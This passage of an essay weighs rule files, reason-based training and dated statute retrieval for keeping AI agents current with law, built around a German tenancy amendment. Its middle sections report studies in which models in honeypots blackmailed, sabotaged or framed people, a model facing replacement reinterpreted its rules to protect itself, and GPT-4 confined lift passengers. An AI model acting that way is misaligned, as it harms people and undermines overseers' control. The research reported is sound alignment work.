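Rewording the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the models, but it also brought back false alarms. Replaced statutes may be harder to spot than replaced internet standards, because a new standard often repeats the title and much of the summary of the old one. I expect the effect of a faulty record to carry over to statutes, though the experiment does not establish that. A rule file should therefore record when a person last checked each rule, and nobody should treat the absence of an alert as confirmation that a rule is current.

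### Rules that stay too strict

Outdated rules are harder to notice when the law has become more lenient, because the agent refuses things that are now legal and the people it refuses may believe it. When the law has become stricter, an agent with the old version breaks it, and a regulator or an injured party may complain.

Courts also sometimes apply outdated law. In October 2019, the Higher Administrative Court of Baden-Württemberg prohibited evening and Sunday afternoon matches in the new stadium of the football club SC Freiburg, relying on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced in September 2017 (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025, *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*). The limits were already five decibels higher when the building permit was issued in November 2018.

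Supporters of written constraints can reply that errors in the constraints can at least be traced. If the landlord's supplier discovers in March 2025 that it missed the amendment, it can correct the rule, run every objection since 1 January through it again and list the tenants who received a wrong letter. This works because the program always treats the same facts the same way, provided the agent stored the facts of each case. If a model had worked from memory instead, the supplier would have to reread the letters.

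It also helps to write constraints that restrict the agent itself. "Reject unsigned objections" requires the agent to act against the tenant, and it became wrong on 1 January 2025. "Do not tell a tenant that an objection is invalid until a lawyer has approved the letter" was sound before the amendment and remains so, but it requires a lawyer to review every such letter. That is little work for a landlord with twelve flats, but a housing company with 100,000 would soon want an exception, which would again contain the rule on the objection's form.

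### Gaps and hidden copies

No list of rules covers all the law that an agent might break, and gaps are dangerous in logic programs. Prolog, for example, treats whatever it cannot prove as false, a convention called negation as failure. In its analysis of the British Nationality Act program, COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, notes that the programmers considered this acceptable where legislation lists all the cases to which a term applies. No supplier's list of prohibitions is complete in that way, so a program that allows any action it finds no rule against will allow illegal actions missing from the list.

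The best reply is to claim only that written constraints suit formal requirements, deadlines, thresholds and tax rates, where the law gives a definite answer that can change overnight. For everything else, the program should by default ask a person or leave the question to another method. In the tenant's case, it is easy to encode whether an email is a valid form of objection, but a program can do little more than pass on the question of whether moving out would be a hardship that outweighs the landlord's interests. Neighbouring rules matter as well. Haufe points out that a tenant needs no objection at all if the landlord's termination is invalid, because the tenancy then continues. An agent that encodes only section 574b could answer correctly about the form of an objection but miss that the tenant doesn't need to object.

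The other problem is that correcting one copy of a rule does not correct the others. The supplier may update its rule file while "in writing" remains in a system prompt, a filter and the model's weights. Kolt and colleagues suggest putting rules on jurisdiction into system prompts, which would add more text to maintain. Outside the software, the landlord's standard termination letter probably contains the old rule too, because under section 568 of the Civil Code landlords should inform tenants of the form and deadline for an objection. An agent with an up-to-date rule file could accept the tenant's email in February and, in March, send the next tenant a letter demanding a signature.

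A careful supplier can keep most of these copies current by generating the prompt, the filter and the letter templates from a single rule file. It should then test the whole agent after each change, for instance by sending it the email of 20 February 2025 and reading the reply, because testing the rule alone would not reveal an outdated line left in the prompt. Editing the file does not change the model's weights, so the program has to check the model's output and override it when it breaks the rule.

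### How much of the upkeep software can do

Keeping rules current by hand takes legal work, and language models could do part of it. The two steps to automate are working out the new text of the statute and translating that text into a rule.

Getting the current text of a law can be difficult. Germany's gazette publishes instructions for changing a statute, such as "replace the word *schriftlich* with the words *in Textform*", but not the amended section. Someone has to apply the instructions to the old text, which lawyers call consolidation. Official consolidated versions can be slow to appear. Prior, Hof and their co-authors cite a federal act on telecommunications privacy that took effect on 14 May 2024 but was still missing from the consolidated text on 30 July 2025.

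Researchers tested whether a language model could apply amendments to legal codes. They collected 908 amendments to sections of four German codes from 140 gazette issues published between 2019 and 2025. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, the old section and the amendment and asked it to produce the new section. They counted a result as exact if it matched the official text apart from spaces and invisible characters. They also tested 117 chains, averaging 2.79 amendments, in which the model applied each later amendment to its own previous output.

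| Code | Single amendments | Exact | Chains | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 162 | 76% | 28 | 29% |
| Civil Code | 177 | 59% | 9 | 56% |
| Commercial Code | 254 | 53% | 37 | 27% |
| Income Tax Act | 315 | 30% | 43 | 2% |
| All four | 908 | 50.3% | 117 | 20.5% |

The drop from a half to a fifth is roughly what accumulating errors would produce. If each step succeeded independently half the time, about 15% of chains of this length would be exact. An early error can also cause later ones. For example, an amendment that replaces "10,000 euros" fails if the model misapplied the earlier amendment that inserted those words.

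A legal expert graded 100 of the inexact results and found that 27 had no real effect on meaning, 24 had a limited or technical effect, 36 materially changed the section, and 12 made a major change or one that affected people's rights. This sample suggests that roughly one in four of all 908 consolidations would have misstated the law in a way that mattered.

Standard measures of text similarity barely reflected this, with average scores between 93% and 98%. Scores would also be high for section 574b if a model ignored the amendment and returned the old text. Prior and colleagues therefore recommend treating every result as a draft for a person to check. Fixing a draft is usually quick, since 78 of the 100 needed at most a local correction.

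I don't think the 50% is a limit on what AI can do. The model was small even for 2025, and current ones would presumably do much better. Some of the errors came from the gazette's PDF files, whose columns garbled the extracted text, especially for the Income Tax Act. Source format seems to matter a great deal. Prior and colleagues report that a Japanese system from 2008 reached 99.47% accuracy on well-structured files, using sixteen hand-written search patterns and no language model. A similar Greek system working from inconsistent PDFs reached 37.1%, and 59.4% after manual corrections. Many German amendments are as uniform as the Japanese ones. The Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, for example, uses a single instruction to replace *schriftlich* with *in Textform* in twelve places in the law on securities custody, which a short script could do. But the study left out five gazette issues with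 retroactive amendments, because the official text it used for comparison does not record backdated changes.

Translating the text into a rule has been tested less. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) combines language models with Prolog to find an inconsistency in section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. A legal expert checked the model's answers while the researchers refined their prompts, so the experiment gives little evidence of how a model would perform alone. The list of amendments can also contain errors. In a case study on Indian rules for rooftop solar panels, Shah and colleagues had an AI system extract 186 links between old clauses and the ones that changed them. Two of them checked a random sample of 34 and, together with a third author, concluded that five were not changes.

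A supplier that must follow only one country's law may not need much of this automation. Five hundred rules would change about six times a year at the rate of Thai civil law and about 25 times at the rate of French tax law. A lawyer can check each of those changes by hand in a few days, if someone notices them. An agent that works in 50 countries, with 500 rules for each, has 25,000 rules and between 290 and 1,250 changes a year, in dozens of languages. At that scale somebody will let a model write the drafts, and the lawyer who signs them will be under pressure to read quickly.

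## The case for teaching the reasons behind the law

Advocates of reason-based training want to teach the model the reasons behind laws because these change less often than the rules. Parliaments often rewrite deadlines, forms and tax rates, but they seldom change their minds about why the law punishes fraud or protects tenants from sudden eviction. Many of these reasons also hold across borders, so a model that has never processed a Portuguese lease can reasonably expect Portuguese law to give tenants some time to find another flat.

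Teaching the reasons also helps in cases that no rule covers. Suppose a landlord tells the agent to record tenants' objections as arriving a week late, so that they miss the deadline. The supplier's list of constraints may well not mention mail logs. A model that has learned that the objection exists to give a tenant in hardship a chance to stay still has grounds to refuse, and the 2025 reform did not change those grounds.

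The argument works best where the stakes are highest, as in criminal law, because there the reason for a rule often nearly determines what the rule says. Someone who understands why fraud is wrong will rarely need to consult the statute.

### How judges use purposes

Purposive interpretation means reading a statute in light of what its makers wanted to achieve. Its rival, textualism, keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that developers who train AI systems on broad principles already work much like judges who decide by principle. The comparison relies on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In Dworkin's account, a judge facing a hard case first discards every reading of the law that does not fit past decisions, then picks from the rest the one that puts the law as a whole in the best moral light.

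Caputo compares the test of fit to pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from a huge body of text, and the moral choice to Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles, the model criticises and revises its own answers using them, and the developer trains it on the revisions. The principles can be very general and still work. Caputo cites an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers replaced the list with roughly one instruction, to do what is good for humanity. The resulting model detected harmful content better than one trained on human ratings, though longer lists gave finer control over particular behaviours.

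The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Caputo also discusses, thinks general principles constrain judges too little. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation by reasoning from the public welfare, a principle broad enough to support almost anything. Sunstein wants judges to start from concrete earlier decisions instead.

Judges have the statute in front of them, whichever method of interpretation they prefer. A judge in Munich who reads section 574b purposively in 2025 starts from the current wording, *in Textform*, and works out what it covers. A model working from memory may start from the old wording, *schriftlich*, even if it has learned well why the law sometimes requires signatures. Legal practice therefore supports using a law's purposes to apply a known text to new facts, but gives little support to using them to work out what the text now is.

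### Whether models agree on a reading

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently language models apply general principles. The researchers turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into rules and asked five open-weight models whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models gave conflicting answers in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring the AI to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they did so in over 85%.

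The team measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of models that give the answer y. With five models, yes-or-no answers and logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if all the answers match, 0.72 if one differs and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The team then took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and told the models how to read them, for instance broadly, like a purposivist, or narrowly, like a textualist. This generally lowered the entropy, though for some rules only a few of the twelve instructions helped. Because the team had picked the rules on which the models disagreed most without guidance, almost any instruction had room to reduce the disagreement. Five models can also agree on a wrong reading, so lower entropy doesn't show that their readings became more accurate.

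Without instructions, the models leaned towards broad readings, which can go badly wrong. He and colleagues had GPT-4 operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, the model shut a couple in the lift to keep them safe, and only later released them. Asimov's laws don't mention lockdowns, but the model inferred a lockdown rule from their purpose.

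### Training on right actions, and on the reasons for them

The closest experimental evidence for reason-based training comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave in honeypots, which are invented situations where an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means. The honeypots offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before the extra training, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs.

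The team first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the AI had declined. Every example showed the right action, but the rate only fell to 15%. They then regenerated the examples with an added instruction that made the AI discuss its values and ethics as it declined, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

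The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice and gets a considered answer in line with Anthropic's constitution. Three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of one), with no honeypots, worked as well as some 85 million tokens of honeypots. Giving advice in a chat is very different from acting alone as an agent on a company's computer, so the result is decent evidence that the reasons an AI learns carry over to new settings.

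Besides giving reasons, the most effective instruction told the AI to work within established rules, object openly to any rule it found unjust, and leave the final decision to humans. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that deference from the effect of the reasons, although a developer of law-following AI would presumably want both. In the last step of producing the advice data, a model rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs instead of about 1%. If Anthropic revised the constitution, it would probably have to rewrite the answers and train again, so updating reasons stored in a model's weights is no quicker than updating rules stored there.

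### The same rules with and without explanations

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared rules stated alone with rules that were explained. The team trained models on invented documents that discuss the specification the models should follow. This stage, called midtraining, comes between pretraining and the fine-tuning that teaches a model how to behave.

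In one small demonstration, the explanation a model had been given determined what it learned from identical examples. During midtraining, one copy of the model received documents that explained an AI's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability. The other copy received documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both copies then went through the same fine-tuning on conversations in which the AI expressed those preferences. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper items in art and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

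For the main comparison the team wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for each, and a third of the same length as the second broke the rules into detailed subrules. After training, the models acted as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and has a chance to do harm to prevent this. The team recorded how often the models engaged in "policy misuse", meaning that they reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harm:

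| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a model that misused purposive reasoning. It treated its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that one of its rules existed to prevent, which gave the rule a purpose that suited the model. Teaching the actual reasons behind the rules left less room for such convenient interpretations.

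The subrules also helped with policy misuse and harmful behaviour overall, so explaining the reasons is not the only way to make up for a list that is too short. According to The Decoder, concrete guidance also worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human. The team studied only one type of misconduct and did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for results. Kutasov and colleagues tested this for their own documents about the constitution and found that the benefit persisted.

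### A stress test with invented rules

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, got weaker results. Their models assign crews to trading runs in an invented world, under a charter with seven clauses. The midtraining documents covered all seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples covered only five. The models learned those five fully, with or without midtraining. On the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses but gave no worked examples.

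In a second setting, the team invented a programming language, "Python 4", with odd rules such as a double semicolon at the end of each line. Compliance with the rules that the fine-tuning did not demonstrate fell as training proceeded.

Like much of the law, these invented rules include details that don't follow from a general principle. The charter is loosely egalitarian, but nobody could derive its cap on each crew's runs per week, or its tie-break by registry rank, from a belief in equality. The team ran most conditions only once. It expects the leading AI companies to have better methods, so the results are probably a lower bound on what reason-based training can do with such rules.

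### What changed between training and test

All these tests involved covariate shift, where the situation is unfamiliar but the right answer stays the same. For example, blackmail was wrong in both the advice chats and the honeypots. No team tested a change in the law by training models on a rule with and without its reasons and then amending the rule. The Thai experiment did use amended law, but it compared texts in the prompt, not ways of training.

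Baines and colleagues came closest to an amendment when they had later training contradict earlier training. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. When the fine-tuning examples were all consistent with the charter, the model followed it 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The model could still recite the charter, and its responses expressed a preference for following it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team saw a similar gap in Gemini 3 Flash, which could list the traits the team was teaching it before it reliably showed them in conversation.

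When a developer updates the law a model has learned, a few hundred examples of the new rule might override a mass of older material, but a few hundred leftover examples of the old rule might also override the new one. Asking the model what the rule is would not show which one it follows.

### New Year's Eve 2024

The tenant's email tests the argument on a real amendment. Requiring a signature helps to prove who made a declaration and discourages people from committing themselves lightly. A tenant who objects to a termination is protecting a home, so the warning against haste matters little and the proof matters more. An email provides some proof, but whether it provides enough depends on how much inconvenience the extra certainty of a signature justifies. A sensible legislature could decide that either way, and the German legislature first required a signature and later accepted email.

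The purposes of the form requirement were the same on 31 December 2024 as on 1 January 2025, so a system that decides from the facts and those purposes alone must give the same answer on both days for the same facts. The correct legal answer was "invalid" on the first day and "valid" on the second, so the system is wrong on one of them, however well it reasons. Kolt and colleagues thought that AI systems could not yet carry out purposive interpretation properly but would probably learn to. Even a system that interpreted purposes perfectly would still need the date the change took effect, which is published in the gazette.

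π can leave out the purposes of the reform itself. The legislature adopted the new wording to serve those purposes, and a model whose training covers the reform can learn the wording as easily as the purposes. Janal's *Gewerberaummietvertrag in Textform* lists relief for businesses and the digitalisation of the economy among them, and Deutscher Mieterbund describes the change as part of a drive to cut administrative burdens while budgets were tight.

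The aims of the legal change would also mislead the model. Cutting paperwork would equally justify letting landlords terminate by email, which section 568 still forbids, and relief for businesses is an odd reason to change the rules for private tenants.

Knowing a rule's purpose does help when a tenant objects through a messaging app. A model that has learned that text form is meant to provide a legible, lasting record of who declared what can work out that a chat message probably qualifies. Willkie's *Schriftform oder Textform* (2025), a law firm's note, lists SMS and WhatsApp alongside email as text form for commercial leases. The model's reasoning works because it starts from the current rule, which requires text form.

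A rule in force sometimes works against its own purpose. *Schriftform vs. Textform*, by another law firm, FPS, explains that the old rule on written form for long commercial leases was originally meant to protect property buyers, who take over the existing leases and need to know their terms. In practice, landlords and tenants used mistakes of form to get out of long leases early. An agent that reasoned from the rule's purpose would have told a landlord that a missing signature on an amendment hardly mattered when nobody was selling the building, and the tenant could then have used the defect to leave.

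### What purposes leave open

Much of the law consists of specific choices that don't follow from its purposes. Under the reform that the Bundestag passed, German businesses must keep account books for ten years, vouchers for eight and other business records for six. Inspectors need time to check accounts, but that need doesn't determine any of these periods. A tenant who objects to the end of a tenancy must do so at least two months before it ends. This gives the landlord time to plan, but a six-week deadline would too.

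Conventions are the extreme case. Britain and Germany have the same reason for making everyone drive on one side of the road, but they chose opposite sides. Sweden switched from left to right in September 1967, although the reason for keeping to one side hadn't changed. An agent that knows only this reason can't tell which side to use when it crosses a border.

In Caputo's account, Dworkin rejects a reading of past cases, even one that fits them, if it draws a line that connects to no general principle of justice. That may be a sound way to treat judge-made law, but legislatures constantly have to draw such lines, because a standard like "a reasonable time" would leave landlords and tenants guessing.

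Amendments tend to alter the parts of a rule that its purpose leaves open, which is largely why purposes stay stable. Most of the changes that Prior and colleagues counted as substantive, such as new deadlines and thresholds, are of this kind. Knowing a law's purpose therefore reveals little about what has changed, which weakens the claim that purposes are a good guide because they change slowly.

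Teaching the reasons behind the law may work better for court decisions, since a judge who overrules a precedent usually argues from principle, and a model taught that principle might predict the change.

### Raz on rules that replace reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a deeper argument against deciding from reasons, most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, the arbitrator should base the decision on the reasons that apply to the two people. Once the decision is made, they should act on it and stop weighing those reasons themselves. Someone who weighs the decision alongside the reasons behind it counts those reasons twice and loses the benefit of having an arbitrator. Raz thought that the rules of any legitimate authority replace the reasons they rest on in the same way.

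On this view, parliament has already weighed certainty against convenience for the tenant's objection, and an agent that weighs them again is doing parliament's job, even when the result is harsh. Siegmund (2025) explains in a lecture that a tenant can claim a continued tenancy only after objecting in the form and by the deadline set in section 574b. In 2024, a seriously ill tenant who objected by email could therefore lose a claim that a signed letter would have saved. An agent with a strong sense of the law's purpose might have wanted to accept that email. The landlord was free to accept it, but the agent would have been wrong to say that the law required it.

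Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate over people if they would act on the right reasons better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, an AI system that judged tenancy policy better than parliament might seem to escape the law's authority. The best answer is that landlord and tenant need the same rule, and one agent's private judgement can't give them that, however good it is. The democratic argument of O'Keefe and his co-authors also supports the law's authority over such a system, because it rests on who made the law rather than how wise the law is.

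### The letter and the spirit

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues against O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's group that the law loses its advantage over human values as a guide for AI as soon as one asks whether the agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit.

Following the letter of the law invites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. An agent told not to misinform tenants about their objections may leave the objections unanswered until the tenants move out. Following the spirit means working out the rule's purpose and acting on it. Hernandez Delgado argues that this takes moral and social judgement, and so "collapses back into value alignment", the problem of giving AI good values, which brings back all the disagreement that relying on law was supposed to avoid. The disagreement among He and colleagues'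 five models gives this argument some support.

The objection is too strong in one respect. Parliaments publish explanatory memoranda and debates, so an agent can find out what a legislature wanted without sharing its values. He and colleagues point out that AI constitutions have no comparable record, so a model has to rely on its own understanding more often when reading a constitution than when reading a statute. Still, a statute usually serves several purposes, and the record seldom ranks them. Tenancy law, for example, protects homes, property and legal certainty. An agent that decides which of these should prevail in a doubtful case is making a value judgement, as Hernandez Delgado maintains.

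### Reasons as a prompt to check

Advocates of reason-based training can accept most of this and make a smaller claim. An agent can use the reasons behind a law to judge when to distrust the rule it remembers, even if they don't show what the law is. It can then look the rule up or ask someone. Raz's theory leaves room for this. He allowed that a clear mistake might not bind, and noted that people can spot one without redoing the calculation. For example, someone who adds up thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction knows the sum is wrong before finding the error.

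This works for rules that have become absurd or cruel. It would have failed for section 574b, because asking a tenant to sign a letter was not absurd. Even an agent that understood form requirements perfectly would have found the old rule sensible and seen no need to check it. It might instead have doubted section 568, which looks outdated next to the new rule on objections but is still in force.

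Training a model to check can also make it check too often. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model began to ask all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?"

A better signal is whether part of a rule follows from the rule's purpose or is a detail someone simply had to pick. An agent that can tell the difference could treat every form, number and date as liable to change. Whether to check a rule then depends on what the check costs. Suppose wrongly rejecting an objection does 5,000 euros of damage on average and a lawyer charges 200 euros to confirm the rule. Asking the lawyer is worth the fee if the chance that the rule has changed is above 200/5,000, or 4%. If a rule changes at the pace of the Thai civil code, a two-year-old memory of it is out of date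 about 2.3% of the time. At the pace of the French tax code, the figure is nearly 10%. With equal stakes, the agent should ask about the tax rule but not about the lease.

But that ranking comes from counting past amendments, and a model could learn it without learning why either rule exists. It also matters only when the check takes a person's time. An agent that can fetch the current text of section 574b for a fraction of a cent doesn't need to wait until it suspects the text has changed.

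## The case for looking up the law in force at the moment of acting

Supporters of law look-up separate the duty to obey the law from what the law says. Training gives the model the duty, which stays the same from year to year, and the model looks up the content whenever it acts. In their Fordham paper, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers make agents law-following in general, instead of hard-coding specific commands and occasionally updating them. Such an agent could finish training in the summer of 2024 and still accept the tenant's email in February 2025, because it would have learned to find out what German law requires of an objection and to comply, without learning anything about signatures. Legal philosophers, following H. L. A. Hart, call such a duty content-independent, meaning that it applies to a rule simply because the rule is law.

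The main practical argument for look-up is that it reduces maintenance. Under written constraints, every supplier of software for landlords has to notice the change to section 574b and edit its own file. Under look-up, one maintainer updates a collection of statutes, and every agent that reads it has the new rule. The company with 500 rules in each of 50 countries, which faced up to 1,250 edits a year, would make none if somebody else kept each country's collection current. Governments and legal publishers often do that already for human readers. Look-up also covers provisions that no supplier thought to list.

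Looking up the law also has to be quick and inexpensive. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent that had to consult a human lawyer about every legal question would lose much of its efficiency, making law-following AI far less attractive. They expect that by the time capable agents are in wide use, AI systems will give good legal advice at machine speed, whether these are the agents themselves or specialised "AI lawyers".

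### An updated target and an updated system

Kolt and colleagues write that the target of legal alignment, the law an AI system should follow, updates "automatically" as legislatures enact, amend and repeal statutes and as accepted methods of interpretation develop. This is an advantage over a company's constitution for its model, which changes only when the company revises it.

But the law can change while what an agent has learned stays the same, so an agent relying on memory became wrong about emailed objections on 1 January 2025. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that getting frequent legal changes into AI systems is a further technical challenge, and that people will have to keep updating both the legal resources and the tests. A developer who tuned an agent to score well on a 2024 benchmark would train the old rule on signatures back into it.

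Before the landlord's agent can write a correct letter, somebody has to load the consolidated statute into a collection, and the agent has to search that collection, find the section and apply it. In the earlier formula for wrong uses per year, λ × D × N, look-up replaces each supplier's delay D with the delay of the collection, which is not zero.

### A dated look-up, step by step

The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt before the model answers. Ordinary systems search for text that resembles the question, which does not work for amended statutes. The old and new versions of section 574b differ by one word, so they resemble a question about an emailed objection almost equally, and a system can distinguish them only by date.

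Prior and colleagues built a system that uses those dates. Applied to the tenant's objection of 20 February 2025, it works like this:

1. **Extract the date.** A search pattern finds the date in the question.
2. **Identify the statute.** The language model names the law that applies, here the Civil Code.
3. **Filter.** The program keeps a version v only if start(v) ≤ t ≤ end(v), where t is the date from the first step. The version with *schriftlich* ended on 31 December 2024, so it drops out.
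4. **Retrieve.** The program finds the relevant sections among those that remain.
5. **Reason.** The model receives the full text of those sections and applies them to the facts.
6. **Cite.** The answer names the provisions it relies on, so that a person can check them.

The team tried two methods for the fourth step. One converts the question and every passage of the statute into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

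sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q stands for the question and d for the passage. It takes the six best passages and returns the whole sections they come from. The other method shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose, much as a lawyer would.

The first step, finding the relevant date, is the most likely to fail outside a test. Test questions state their dates, so a pattern that recognises dates can find them. A real file may contain a termination from November 2024, an email from January 2025 and a lease from 2016, and choosing the date that decides the case is a legal question that no search pattern can settle.

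### The German test

Prior and colleagues tested the system on 312 questions about six German statutes, including the Civil Code, the Income Tax Act and the Code of Criminal Procedure. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions from pairs of old and new versions of the law, so that each answer would depend on the amendment. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 drafts and rejected more than half, often because the amendment was only editorial or because both versions led to the same result.

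Of the accepted questions, 115 concern amendments made after 1 November 2024, later than the training data of the two models that answered them. Answering another 113 requires an earlier version of a single section. One is whether a police officer could order a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without first asking a judge who was available, five months before an amendment allowed it. The remaining 84 require several sections, at least one in an earlier version.

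Each model answered in four settings: from memory, with web search, and with the dated collection searched in each of the two ways. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers from 0 to 1 on the outcome, the reasoning, the provisions cited and the version of the law applied. The table gives the percentage of answers with a full mark for the outcome, then the percentage with a full mark for the version.

| Questions and model | Memory | Web search | Dated, by similarity | Dated, by contents |
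|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New law (115)** | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 40 / 14 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 75 | 83 / 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 / 5 | 63 / 56 | 87 / 70 | 83 / 71 |
| **Old law, one section (113)** | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 56 | 73 / 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 73 | 81 / 68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 50 / 48 | 44 / 47 |
| **Old law, several sections (84)** | | | | |
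| GPT-5.2 | 43 / 18 | 39 / 31 | 57 / 40 | 62 / 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 10 | 64 / 58 | 74 / 52 | 79 / 67 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 / 10 | 30 / 11 | 39 / 30 | 45 / 32 |

On new law, the dated collection doubled GPT-5.1's share of right outcomes and more than tripled Claude Sonnet 3.7's. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would be right about half the time. Answering from memory, both models did worse than that. A model that confidently applies the old rule should do worse than a guess, because the team chose questions on which that rule gives the wrong result. Neither model earned full marks for reasoning on any question when answering from memory.

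The two ways of searching the dated collection did not differ significantly on new law. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter on a subset of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially. They conclude that retrieving law from the right period matters more than the search method.

Having the right text did not guarantee a good answer. With the dated collection, only about half of the answers on new law earned full marks for reasoning. On single-section questions about old law, DeepSeek V3.2 applied the right version about four times as often with the collection as from memory, but its share of correct outcomes rose only from 37% to between 44% and 50%.

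An agent whose search fails can still act safely by declining to answer and passing the case to a person. On the questions that need several sections, GPT-5.2 declined to answer 20 of 84 when it searched by similarity and only 3 when it worked from memory. With the search, 19% of answers were wrong or only partly right, compared with 54% from memory.

The study has some weaknesses. The prompt for answering from memory included an instruction to rely only on the legal texts provided, but there were none, so that instruction probably caused some of the refusals. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 questions in that setting. A legal expert who graded 192 of the answers agreed well with the automatic grader (κ = 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on answers from memory and web search. The five models are about a year old or older. Newer models should reason better about a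 statute they are given, but they also have a knowledge cutoff.

### Why web search did worse

Web search helped Claude a lot and the other models little. GPT-5.2 reached fewer correct outcomes on old law with web search than without it.

Search engines favour current pages, which partly explains the results for old law. Prior and colleagues split the historical questions at October 2014. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on the later questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other settings the gap was small and not statistically significant. A search for the rule on blood samples mostly returns pages about the rule as it stands today. Prior and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models that sorted search results ranked passages higher after researchers put a later date on them and left the content unchanged. Both the search engine and the model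 that reads its results can therefore favour recent text.

This cannot explain the poor results on new law, where a preference for recent pages should have helped. GPT-5.1 improved only from 40% to 47%, and its score for applying the right version barely changed. One likely reason is that GPT-5.1 decided whether to search, whereas with the dated collection a program ran the search every time. A model is less likely to search when it remembers a clear answer, and nothing in its memory shows that a rule has changed since its cutoff.

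A script also searched the web automatically for DeepSeek V3.2 and pasted in the snippets that Google returned, and the model gained about three points. Snippets are often too short to contain a whole provision, and web pages mix the text of a statute with commentary of uncertain date. After the reform of section 574b, years of older articles telling tenants to sign their objections were still online.

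### Training an agent to search by date

Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, trained a model to look up the law as it stood in a particular year. They started with a small version of Qwen2.5 and trained it by reinforcement learning on 3,584 questions about Chinese law. The model could search the web, read pages and query a collection of 16 major statutes in all their historical versions.

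The reward depended on the format and correctness of the final answer, not on the use of dates, but the number of searches that included a date rose from about 100 to more than 250 during training. On two test sets, the finished agent made 502 and 537 dated searches, while other search agents built on the same base model and trained on the same questions made between 97 and 227. The finished agent seems to have learned to add dates because they led to right answers.

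The team's look-up tool has the same steps as the German one, but a language model extracts the date, and three searches run side by side. One matches keywords, one compares vectors, and one uses BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. The tool merges the three rankings:

score(d) = 3 / (60 + r₁) + 2 / (60 + r₂) + 1 / (60 + r₃)

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the positions of provision d in the keyword, vector and BM25 rankings. A provision that ranks first for keywords, third for vectors and tenth for BM25 scores 0.095. One that ranks twentieth for keywords but first for both vectors and BM25 scores 0.087. The weights therefore favour a provision named exactly in the query, which suits law because people often cite rules by number.

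The largest gain was in reciting a given article as it read in a given year. The agent scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct wording, and the best competitor, DeepSeek-V3.2 without any tools, scored 63.3. Most of that gain must come from the collection, since an agent that has fetched the article only needs to copy it. The trained agent averaged 49.1 on the other six tasks in the main test, and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 48.4. Several models without search did better than the agent on a task that asks for the right conclusions about a legal case. But the agent did far better than other search agents of its size, which averaged at most 36.7 on those six tasks.

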